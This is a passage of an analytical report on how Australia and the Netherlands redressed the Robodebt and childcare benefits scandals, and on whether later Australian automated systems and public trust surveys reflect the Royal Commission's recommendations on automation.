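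The Ombudsman thought the agency should have paused all potentially affected debts while it sorted them. This would have delayed the collection of some valid debts, but the agency could have collected those later, whereas a later refund does not undo the harm to a family that has gone a month without rent money. The Ombudsman also criticised the agency for having no plan to contact people whose debts did not qualify for a refund, and for not making clear that it might raise a refunded debt again by another method.

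The government announced in May 2020 that it would repay the money, and later that year it agreed to settle the first class action. Most of the $1.2 billion (in Australian dollars) that news reports often gave as the settlement's value consisted of refunds and cancelled debts. The new money was $112 million for about 400,000 people, or roughly $280 each before legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, which would come to about $1,100 each if about 433,000 people shared it equally, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

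The second payment was more than four times the first, for largely the same wrong. The main difference was that the Royal Commission had since published evidence of what officials knew. The government therefore saved money for several years by concealing that evidence from the people it had harmed.

Michigan agreed in October 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle *Bauserman*, about as much as the agency had already refunded.

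### The Dutch compensation scheme

The Dutch government decided in 2020 to compensate parents and soon set a minimum payment of €30,000. It has since paid about 44,000 people. Parents who lost more can claim additional damages, but this part of the scheme has become extremely slow. The Ministerie van Financiën (2026), the Dutch finance ministry, reported in July that parents had made more than 20,000 of these claims and that it expected about 26,000. One committee's queue would have taken at least another ten to twenty years to clear, so the ministry is moving parents to faster routes. It wants to have compensated everyone by the end of 2027.

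A new route called MijnHerstel ("my recovery") had dealt with just over 500 parents in its first half-year, and about 75 had signed a settlement. A foundation that handles claims differently had 7,250 open claims and would have to complete about 400 a month to finish by the end of 2027.

Parents can go to court when the ministry misses a deadline, and judges can order it to pay a penalty for each further day of delay. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. The ministry acknowledged that its system had not been equipped to help so many parents on time. A pause on debt collection lasted as long as the delayed assessments did, with the unintended effect that some parents lost track of what they owed, as the government acknowledged to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

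Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink had to repay tens of thousands of euros after the tax authority wrongly labelled them as fraudsters. A court ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully, but in September 2026 they were still seeking compensation for their actual losses. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that an independent examination had just found that the affair psychologically harmed the parents and their children. Their lawyer believed it was the first such finding in a civil case.

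Money cannot repair some of the damage. Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*. The scandal may not have caused every removal, since some of the families had other problems, and only a review of the files could establish which ones it caused. The government had promised a review, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that it was not going ahead for the time being. About 300 of the children then petitioned parliament to have their files reassessed, and EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) quotes a professor whose university has been ready for years to do the research.

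### What a generous standard of proof costs

The Dutch government had demanded that parents prove every cost, but it asked them for very little proof when it compensated them. Many had lost their allowance for not answering letters. If the compensation office could not find copies of those letters, it accepted the parent's account that they had never arrived. It usually treated this as a sign that the tax authority had been biased against the parent, who then qualified for compensation.

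On 15 June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents were not really victims. It relied on seven people close to the assessments and on internal emails and memos (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 each, these parents would have received at least €600 million. The sources also said that wrongly recognising so many people had delayed help for real victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026).

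The tax authority had kept a database of its letters all along. Government auditors looked up 130 compensated parents in it and found a record of the first request for information for all 130, and of a reminder for 129 (Auditdienst Rijk, *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties*, 2026). In a February letter, the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) accepted that the database was correct and complete.

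This is strong evidence that the authority sent the letters, but weaker evidence that the parents were not victims. The database contains dates but not the letters themselves, and a letter can go to the wrong address, as Amato's did. Ten of the parents had sent in information, which may support their complaints. Others replied after the authority had closed the database for that year. Palmen (2026) told parliament that failing to answer a letter was never a separate ground for compensation, and that a parent might also qualify because of the harsh rules or a false accusation of gross negligence. She rejected the figure of 20,000. But she reported that 87 per cent of parents had replied to the letters or reminders, which would be hard to explain if large numbers of letters had gone missing.

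Counting a missing letter in a parent's favour can be expensive. Eerenberg (2026), another junior finance minister, confirmed that a mother, a father and their three children had received €718,250 in total after the office recognised the mother as a victim. The children then sued for more. On 24 June 2026 a court accepted the letter records as evidence and found that the children had not shown that their mother was treated unlawfully. Eerenberg noted that the court had not ruled on whether the family deserved its compensation, and the children could still appeal. He called the decision to count missing letters this way a political choice, which parliament had widely supported.

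That choice was reasonable at the start. Suppose 1,000 people apply and, as NRC's figures would imply, about 550 are real victims. Paying everyone means 450 wrong payments, or €13.5 million. If the office insisted on documents and 60 per cent of the victims could not produce them, it would turn away 330 people whom the state had already wronged. Paying everyone would therefore cost about €41,000 for each victim saved from a wrongful refusal, in addition to that person's own compensation. Many people would consider this a fair price, especially since the state had kept such poor files.

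The calculation changes once the office can easily tell some of the cases apart. A generous standard of proof is a rule for deciding cases where evidence is missing, and does not require officials to leave existing evidence unread. The office could have checked the database, told parents what it showed, and given them a chance to explain. Palmen admits that staff had warned before 2024 that it was implausible that so many letters had gone missing, and that one had reported that records existed. Officials assessed these warnings under the existing policy and usually reaffirmed it.

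The government will not reclaim the money. This seems right, since many parents may have forgotten a letter from ten years earlier, and demanding repayment again would repeat the original harm. Palmen also refuses to reassess the files, on the grounds that this would be impractical and would upset parents. But a random sample of 400 of the 44,000 files, with a guarantee that nobody would lose money, could estimate the share of wrong payments to within about five percentage points. Her refusal is striking because her own 2017 memo asked the tax authority to face an uncomfortable fact about its past decisions, although the parents in that case, unlike these parents, stood to gain from the truth.

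### Did anyone answer for it?

The Royal Commission referred people to other bodies in a sealed chapter of its report, including six to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024, the anti-corruption commission announced that it would not investigate the six. About 900 people complained, and the inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had stayed too closely involved in the decision despite a connection with one of the six. The commission reversed its decision in February 2025 and published its report on them, *Operation Myrtleford*, in 2026, about three years after the referrals.

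In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell and Leon, had broken the public service's code of conduct. It could recommend penalties such as fines or demotion only for those still in the public service. An official who expects to be disciplined can therefore avoid most of the consequences by leaving. The Royal Commission had recommended allowing a formal disciplinary declaration against former staff.

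Dutch politicians resigned, but prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority. Janet Ramesar, a victim who became a city councillor, told NRC in 2024 that people had filed complaints against officials, "but in the end nothing happened".

### Which explanations does the evidence support?

Inquiries can usually document what officials did, because emails and drafts survive, but they have to infer most motives. The Australian Commission signalled its inferences with phrases such as "the only rational explanation". Some of the officials it criticised disputed its conclusions.

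Pressure to deliver savings is well documented in Australia. The Commission found that Campbell knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, because the government could not have achieved the promised savings without averaging. Once the department had promised the money, stopping was "never an option". But this pressure explains the early years better than the later ones, because the government continued even when it became clear after 2017 that it would never achieve the savings.

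Fear of liability and embarrassment fits the later years better. The Dutch committee listed fear of financial and legal consequences and bad publicity among the explanations people had given for the delay. The Australian evidence is less direct. Campbell, for example, stopped a consulting firm from delivering a nearly finished report on the scheme's defects, and the Commission inferred that she wanted to protect the department's reputation and her own.

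Several Australian witnesses said that hierarchy made staff afraid to give their superiors bad news and left government lawyers feeling unable to question a practice their department had adopted. This was made worse because the department that understood the law was not the one running the scheme. Hierarchy also helps explain why people who were not dishonest went along with the scheme. The Commission did not think Leon had acted in bad faith when she was slow to pass on the Solicitor-General's opinion, and suggested that a culture older than her appointment had affected her.

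Stigma against claimants is documented, but its effect on the delay is mostly inferred. Ministers talked about cracking down on welfare cheats, and in 2017 Alan Tudge's office used the media to release information about people who had complained. The Commission called this an abuse of power. No document could prove it, but officials probably found complaints easier to dismiss when they came from people whom ministers had described as undeserving.

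Honest legal disagreement explains some of the resistance. The two Australian officials who first proposed averaging were not lawyers and had misread a section of the legislation. The Commission found no evidence that they knew averaging was unlawful. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court agreed with tax officials' reading of the law until October 2019. The explanation is weak for senior Australian officials after March 2017, because they could have appealed if they honestly believed that a tribunal had misread the law.

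The dispute over Dutch compensation offers a rough test of these explanations. The government was giving money away and trying to be kind to claimants, so neither savings nor stigma can explain why it ignored its staff. NRC's anonymous sources said that ministers and senior officials feared being accused again of treating citizens unfairly. Palmen disputes this account, but if it is right, officials may resist correcting an error, whichever side it favours, when admitting it would discredit a policy they have already defended.

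## Did Australia's later systems follow the Robodebt inquiry's advice?

Disciplining the officials who ran Robodebt does little for people who depend on other automated systems. Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations, 17.1 and 17.2, covered automation across the Australian government, and the government's use of two other systems since then shows whether it followed them. One cancels the benefits of job seekers who miss appointments or other required tasks. The other determines how much help older people get at home.

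### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

In recommendation 17.1, the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider laws to create a consistent legal framework for automated services. Where an agency automated its decisions, the Commission wanted people to have a clear way to seek review. It wanted the agency to say on its website that it used automation and explain in plain language how the process worked. It also wanted the agency to publish its algorithms and business rules (the instructions that turn a law into steps a program can follow) so that independent experts could examine them.

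In Recommendation 17.2, the inquiry asked the government to consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making systems. The body would check how the systems worked technically and whether they were fair, unbiased and easy to use.

These measures would have made Robodebt harder to sustain. If the Department of Human Services had published its averaging rule, any welfare lawyer could have compared it with the legislation. An auditor with its own powers could have recalculated a sample of debts without relying on the legal assurances that misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

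The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. This committed it to little, because a government can consider a law for years without proposing one. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation on the framework from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, three years after the Commission reported, the government assigned the framework to the Attorney-General. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill on automated decisions that September, but such bills seldom pass without the government's support.

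### A change in the law that never reached the software

Australians on unemployment payments must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Private companies that provide employment services set most of these tasks. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people who miss a task without a valid reason get a demerit point. After five demerits and two checks on whether they can meet their obligations, they enter a "penalty zone". There, the first missed task costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and reapply. At A$715.10 a fortnight, the lowest rate quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), all three penalties would cost about A$2,500.

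Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who kept missing tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion over whether to impose the penalty, but they had to consider the person's circumstances first. An official might, for example, spare someone who had no good excuse for missing an appointment but would lose their home without the money.

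Nobody changed the software to match the law, and it went on cancelling payments automatically. By July 2024 it had cancelled the payments of 964 people without anyone considering their circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. Some of these people would probably have lost their payments under the proper process too, but it is impossible to say how many because no official had made the judgment the law required.

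Robodebt's averaging rule conflicted with the law from the beginning, whereas this program became unlawful only when the law changed, so even thorough testing at its launch in 2018 would not have revealed the problem. Two agencies shared responsibility for the system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote the policy and developed the new law, and Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, paid and cancelled benefits. The Ombudsman found that the department had not consulted its own operational staff or Services Australia enough while drafting the law. Both agencies ran quality checks, but neither noticed the error. A check that compares a program only with its original specification cannot detect that the specification is out of date.

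Publishing the business rules, as recommendation 17.1 proposed, would have given outsiders a chance to notice this error, even if they couldn't program. A welfare advocate who knew that the law had changed from requiring cancellation to making it discretionary would only have needed to see that the program still cancelled payments automatically.

The employment department did better than its counterparts in the Robodebt years in one respect, because it eventually reported the problem to the Ombudsman itself. But the Ombudsman found a significant delay between the department's discovery of the error and 4 July 2024, when its secretary paused the cancellations. The secretary took another five months to formally tell the Ombudsman. After the pause, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a related section of the law, which the department did not deal with until September.

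The Act that created the discretion also required the department's secretary to establish a "Digital Protections Framework", a safeguard for one automated system. More than three years later the secretary had still not done so, and the Ombudsman had to recommend that the department comply. Agencies could also fail to follow the general law on automation proposed in recommendation 17.1 unless somebody has the job of checking that they obey it, which was the purpose of recommendation 17.2.

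### How the aged care tool sets a level of care

On 1 November 2025 Australia introduced Support at Home, a program that subsidises care for older people who want to stay in their own homes. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days. An assessor interviews each applicant and records the answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm uses these answers to assign the person a numbered classification level, and higher levels bring more funding. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

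Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe how the classification works. The assessor's answers can include scores from any of 11 clinically validated tests, covering matters such as mobility, memory and incontinence. The algorithm then considers three things:

- what the person is able to do
- how well the person's needs are already being met
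- "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and needs

The audit office describes the algorithm as rules-based. That is fair for the first two layers, which the Aged Care Rules 2025 set out. The third layer uses regression equations, formulas whose weights analysts estimate from past data. The Rules do not contain these equations, so two people could match on every published criterion and still receive different levels because of a formula neither could look up.

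Assessors use clinical judgment to decide which tests to use, how to score them and how to record what the person says in the tool. For ongoing home support, the tool then sets the level automatically from those entries. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision, but has no legal power to choose a different level. If the assessor finds a mistake in what they entered, the delegate can request a correction within 42 days, but neither of them can change a level that looks wrong when the entries are right.

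This arrangement may also make the department's data less accurate. An assessor who thinks a frail client needs more help can get the client a higher level only by changing the answers, and some may be tempted to exaggerate. The department's records would then show clients in worse health than they are, with levels that appear to fit them.

Critics have also questioned the tests themselves. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* argues that each of the 11 measures has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. If every test were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, 86 per cent of people who took three tests would have no wrong score, compared with 57 per cent of those who took all 11. Assessors use only the tests a case calls for, so the figure for all 11 overstates the problem. Some wrong scores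 would also be too small to affect the level, or would cancel out. Even so, the argument shows that the tests could be unreliable in combination despite good evidence for each one.

### How assessors lost the override

The department tested the tool's questions in a trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months. It then hired the consultants Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry reviewed the data but not the models built from them. They assumed the system would at first run alongside existing funding assessments, and called it prudent to operate any such system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. They wrote that it was "out of scope" to assess whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

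Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them, which left fewer than 660 results from each test. Very few people completed the memory and thinking tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, until the department reminded assessors to use them halfway through the trial.

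In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override, according to evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The department later collected much more data, and says that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. But the government made its decision before that financial year began, so those assessments cannot have been the reason.

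On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to issue a revised manual restricting overrides and telephone the organisations that employ assessors. The new manual allowed overrides only to recommend residential care or a short-term program, such as restorative or end-of-life care. Assessors could no longer move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department described this as a clarification based on legal advice, but its prepared questions and answers included the statement "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

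That statement introduced a question about how anyone would know the algorithm gave the right result. The prepared answer was that the algorithm rested on data from more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgment when filling in the tool, and that the department would monitor and update it. The size of the dataset is weak evidence of accuracy, because if the tool's questions omitted something that affects how much care people need, another 22,000 assessments with the same questions would not reveal the omission. Another answer was that overrides would not be allowed for Indigenous people and that assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests instead, although the trial had produced relatively little data from the test designed for Indigenous people.

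The computer system still prompted assessors for a reason whenever they overrode a result. The department could have used those reasons to find the algorithm's mistakes, but it planned to look for overrides that broke the new guidance and raise them with assessors' employers through contract management. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

On 19 October 2025, two weeks before the launch, an official discussed Robodebt recommendation 17.1 in an email to colleagues and wrote that independent experts could examine the classification algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The official also acknowledged that the Rules left out the regression equations, and noted that the department had taken the same approach with its funding algorithm for residential care. The department therefore knew before the launch that the classification algorithm was suitable for the kind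 of scrutiny the Commission had recommended, but it did not publish further information about it until 6 October 2026.

### What the review figures can tell

Older people who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reported about 800 requests by late March 2026. By early June the total had reached 989, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The department had affirmed 92 of the decisions and varied or set aside 132.

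Reviewers changed the result in 59 per cent of the 224 cases they had decided. That is a high proportion, but it is not the tool's error rate, because people who think their level is too low are much more likely to ask for a review than people who are satisfied. A review can also succeed because the assessor entered something incorrectly or the person supplied new information, and in either case the algorithm may have processed the original answers as intended.

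The true error rate could be far lower, but the figures cannot establish that either. Many people who receive too little care never object, because they are ill, do not understand the notice or miss the deadline. Suppose the tool produces 100,000 results and reviewers decide every case correctly. Very different error rates could then lead to the same review figures:

| | 1% of results are wrong | 10% of results are wrong |
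|---|---|---|
| People with a wrong result | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Those among them who ask for a review | 500 | 500 |
| People with a right result who ask for a review | 350 | 350 |
| Share of reviews that change the result | 59% | 59% |

Nobody knows whether the share of people with a wrong result who ask for a review is closer to half, as in the left-hand column, or to one in twenty, as in the right-hand column.

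The 224 cases may not be typical of the 989. If reviewers started with the simplest cases, such as obvious data entry errors, the early success rate would be misleadingly high. Depending on the outcomes of the other 765 requests, the final rate could be anywhere between 13 and 91 per cent, assuming every request ends in a decision.

Reviews probably also miss the most important kind of error, in which the algorithm assigns the wrong level of support to a correctly described person. According to the department's papers, the Rules do not allow anyone to approve a level of ongoing support other than the one the tool produces. If reviewers must follow the same Rules, they can correct the answers and run the algorithm again, but they cannot overrule its result. The original decision would then count as affirmed, so some of the 92 people whose reviews failed may have received a level that most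 clinicians would consider wrong.

The nearly sixfold rise in requests is better evidence that something changed for the worse, though it has several possible causes. Support at Home was a new program, and news coverage may have encouraged people to complain. The loss of the override may also have added requests, because an assessor who could once have fixed a doubtful result during the assessment now had to leave the older person to request a review.

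### The Ombudsman's findings in October 2026

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation of the aged care assessment tool in April 2026. The commissioners for human rights and age discrimination supported the investigation and called human oversight essential (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He was concerned that assessors could not change results they considered clinically inappropriate, and that the department had not adequately explained to the public how an assessor's answers produced a result. He concluded that the department had complied with neither recommendation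 17.1 nor 17.2.

The finding on recommendation 17.2 is somewhat harsh, because no single department could create an auditor for the whole government. But the department could have arranged independent audits of its own tool. The finding on recommendation 17.1 is easier to defend, because the department could have explained and published the algorithm itself.

The report said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent, whereas the official had denied in an email a year earlier that it was one. Both descriptions are reasonable, because staff with the equations could trace any result step by step, but an older person or an outside expert without them could not. The Ombudsman welcomed the information that the department released on 6 October, but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Whether they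 can is a good test of whether the department has published enough, because an expert who can enter a client's answers and get the same level can also find out which answers matter and whether small changes in them have unreasonable effects.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong, so the report doesn't show whether the tool usually gets people's needs right. In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

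The Ombudsman's main proposal was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

A Senate committee later supported the same reform. The Community Affairs References Committee began its *Support at Home Program* inquiry on 4 November 2025, three days after the program started. At one hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked departmental officials what the point of human assessors was if they could not override the algorithm. In its interim report in late November 2026, the committee recommended that clinicians be able to override it, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).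 Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the law changed immediately, and adds the sensible caution that an override would not fix the software's faults.

The evidence that the tool has harmed people's health is weaker than the evidence that it lacks safeguards. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) warned that features of the program were "all too often" speeding up people's decline and pushing them into residential care or hospital. But it attributed this to the combination of the assessment tool, the charges people must pay, rising prices and heavy reliance on hardship applications. The charges could cause such decline even if the tool worked perfectly, for example when someone goes without a shower aide because of the fee.

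### The department's case for consistency

The department had a serious argument for not letting assessors change the results. Aged care funding is limited, so giving one person a higher level can leave less for somebody else. When assessors can depart from the standard, people with the same needs may get different amounts depending on who visits them. A client whose articulate daughter sits in on the assessment might get more than one who lives alone and plays down every difficulty. The department says its algorithm gives the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, has defended the reforms by saying that the old system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. If he is right, human judgment had also been producing many errors.

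Whether an override would help depends on how well assessors use it. Suppose the algorithm puts 150 of 1,000 people at the wrong level. If assessors correct 100 of these results but wrongly change 40 that were right, errors fall to 90. If they wrongly change 120 instead, errors rise to 170. The general evidence on human oversight is consistent with either outcome.

The department could have tested which was more likely. Assessors could override results until the end of October 2025, so senior clinicians could have reviewed a sample of overridden cases without knowing which level came from the algorithm. If they had usually preferred the algorithm's level, the department would have had good evidence for removing the override. Neither its prepared answers nor its reported reply to the Ombudsman cites such a comparison.

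The equity argument is also weakened because a person with a persistent family is more likely to send a written objection within 28 days, just as that family might once have influenced an assessor. Removing the override may therefore have delayed the advantage of having good advocates until after the older person has received too little care. Consistency is also valuable only if the tool measures the right things. If it overlooked a common problem, it would treat everyone with that problem badly.

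A limited override would keep most of the benefits of standard treatment. The department could require a written reason and a second clinician's approval, and publish how often each assessment organisation used the override. This would take time and money, and some unequal treatment would remain, but assessors would no longer have to approve results they believed were unsafe.

### Has the government followed the advice?

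Unlike Robodebt and the job-seeker system, the aged care tool is inflexible by law. The job-seeker software left out discretion that the law required, whereas in aged care the Rules themselves removed the discretion. A court could rule against Robodebt because its debts had no proper legal basis, but an older person whose level follows the Rules exactly could not win on that ground. The protections in 17.1 and 17.2 matter more for such a system, since lawfulness alone gives people little reason to trust it.

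By early December 2026, the government had fully met neither recommendation:

| Recommendation | Position | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1: a consistent legal framework | The government has held a consultation and assigned the work to the Attorney-General, but has not legislated. | Unmet |
| 17.1: a clear path to review | Older people can request a review, but the Rules appear to limit what reviewers can change. | Partly met |
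| 17.1: plain explanations | The Ombudsman found that the public information on the aged care tool was inadequate. | Unmet |
| 17.1: published rules and algorithms | The department has published much of the aged care algorithm, but outsiders may not be able to reproduce its results. | Partly met |
| 17.2: a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | No such body exists. | Unmet |

Recommendation 17.1 is partly met and 17.2 is unmet. The judgements on review, explanation and publication are based on the aged care tool, and other agencies may have done better or worse. The Commission asked the government only to "consider" a framework and an auditor, and the government could reply that it has been doing so. That reading fits the wording, but it would let the government satisfy both recommendations without changing anything for the people they were meant to protect.

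Existing watchdogs do part of the job of the body proposed in 17.2. The Ombudsman investigated both systems, and the audit office lists aged care assessment as a possible subject for an audit. But the Ombudsman reported on the job-seeker system more than a year after the cancellations stopped, and on the aged care tool almost a year after assessors lost the power to override it. The proposed body would have monitored such systems continuously and examined their technical workings. Its work would have covered questions such as the accuracy of the aged care algorithm, which the Ombudsman did not test.

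The government has promised an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, and expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027. It also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. That route could help people whose situations are too unusual for any standard set of questions to capture, but it may do much less for people affected by a common error. For instance, if the algorithm underestimates the needs of everyone with early dementia, any one of them will struggle to show that their case is exceptional.

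## How can public trust rise without being earned?

Nobody has measured how often Australia's aged care tool assigns the wrong level of care. Researchers do regularly survey how people feel about government AI, but those surveys cannot show whether a system deserves trust. Governments still watch the survey results closely because many officials see public distrust as an obstacle to using more AI. They can improve the results by making their systems better, or by finding something that raises confidence regardless of how good the systems are.

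### What the surveys measure

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of people in OECD member countries, most of which are wealthy democracies. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when using AI, and the OECD counted ratings of 6 or more as confident. On average, 43 per cent were confident that services would be better tailored to individual needs, and 42 per cent that costs would fall. Fewer were confident that agencies would keep humans in charge of critical decisions (37 per cent), treat people fairly (35 per cent), be open about their use of AI (34 per cent) or protect personal information (32 per cent).

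The OECD's label "very skeptical" is too strong for the 35 per cent of people who were not confident of any outcome, because that group would include anyone who chose the midpoint or "don't know" every time. Such answers made up as much as a quarter of the total.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, asked 48,340 people in 47 countries how confident they were that their government would put the public's interests first when developing and using AI. In advanced economies, 26 per cent had high confidence, 32 per cent moderate and 42 per cent low. A minister could truthfully report this result as 58 per cent having at least moderate confidence, while an opponent could report that only 26 per cent had high confidence.

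Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. At least 65 per cent of Norwegians had moderate or high confidence in this survey, yet over 40 per cent of Norwegians in the OECD survey were not confident of any outcome. People seem to express more confidence when asked a general question about the public interest than when asked specific questions about privacy or fairness.

More recent British polls show low trust in public sector AI. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that 40 per cent of more than 2,000 UK adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all. In a 2026 Ipsos UK poll, more people saw risks than benefits in public sector AI, according to Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*.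 *Government must do more than lean on AI to restore public trust* reports that, in the same research, net trust in the government to deliver the outcomes people want had fallen from minus 40 to minus 50 in a year.

The fall in general trust makes the AI results harder to interpret, because the OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more positive about its AI. Confidence in a benefits program could therefore drop because a government had become unpopular, even if the program had not changed. In the OECD's regression analysis, people who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident of 0.39 more of the six AI outcomes, on average, than people who did not. Believing that agencies used personal data only for legitimate purposes made a smaller difference, of 0.25. Climate policy doesn't show how well an agency calculates debts, so the survey partly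 measures people's general opinion of government.

### Benefit decisions and the people who depend on them

In a 2024 OECD survey, 40 per cent of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes would be good for users, 25 per cent thought it would not, and 30 per cent were unsure. Just 44 per cent were confident that governments would use AI to assess applications only when this was safe and trustworthy.

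People in Britain are more worried. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, the main British payment for people on low incomes. After a brief explanation, 47 per cent considered it beneficial and 59 per cent were concerned, up from 44 per cent two years earlier, though the two samples differ somewhat. With so few people aware of these systems, hardly any of this opinion can be based on how well they work.

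The public's concerns are still sensible, and Robodebt's critics could have raised the same ones. Sixty per cent worried that officials would rely too heavily on the technology, and the same share worried that it would not take account of individual differences.

People who are more likely to need benefits were warier of AI. In the British survey, 68 per cent of people on low incomes were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63 per cent of the public. Among Black respondents, 71 per cent were concerned about the use of AI in welfare decisions. The OECD likewise found slightly more scepticism among people with money worries.

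A low income is only a rough guide to who claims benefits. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, compared claimants with non-claimants in surveys of 3,249 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose between waiting for a public servant's decision and getting a faster one from an AI program that wrongly refused more people.

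*False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version of the research, reports that UK participants on average accepted a loss of five percentage points in accuracy for each week saved. Among 1,000 eligible applicants, that could mean 50 more wrongful refusals so that the rest could hear a week sooner. Claimants were less willing to make this trade. In both countries, they scored about six points lower than other people on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

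A survey of the whole population would barely show that gap. If a fifth of the sample are claimants, as in the American study, a six-point difference between claimants and non-claimants changes the overall average by only 1.2 points. Officials who have never claimed benefits also cannot safely guess claimants' views. British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, even though they were paid for accurate guesses.

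Australian evidence on benefit decisions is thinner. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the policy paper behind her private member's bill, Chaney (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions. But the 761 responses came from her constituency, and people with strong views were probably more likely to reply. *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, from the Attorney-General's Department, summarises a national consultation that received only 20 survey responses, far too few to measure public opinion.

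### Did the scandals damage trust?

Some victims have lost trust in the government. When he presented his committee's report, van Nispen (2024) quoted a man who had seen the government as unreliable ever since the Dutch employee insurance agency falsely accused him of fraud. Jurgen Deceuninck, a victim of the childcare benefits scandal, said he trusted only the few individuals who meant well and fought alongside the parents. His distrust is well informed, and he can still recognize people who have earned his trust.

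The effect on everyone else is much harder to establish. Surveys by Statistics Netherlands found that trust in the lower house of parliament rose in 2020 and fell steeply over the next two years. The childcare scandal may have contributed to the fall, but lockdowns, a record-long coalition negotiation and rising prices may have too.

In 2025, 54 per cent of people in Australia expected the government to regulate new technologies appropriately, up at least five points from 2023, according to the OECD. Confidence in how agencies use personal data also rose by at least five points. Robodebt was already notorious in 2023, so these surveys don't measure any damage it had done by then. But they suggest that confidence can recover while the Royal Commission's main recommendations on automation remain unmet.

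Comparisons between countries do not show whether the scandals reduced trust either. Gillespie and colleagues list 13 countries where at least half of people had low confidence in their government's use of AI, including the United States, Japan and Ireland. Australia and the Netherlands are not on the list, but confidence there might have been even higher without their scandals. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to have measured trust in the agencies just before and after the news broke, or to compare similar people who had and had not heard about it.

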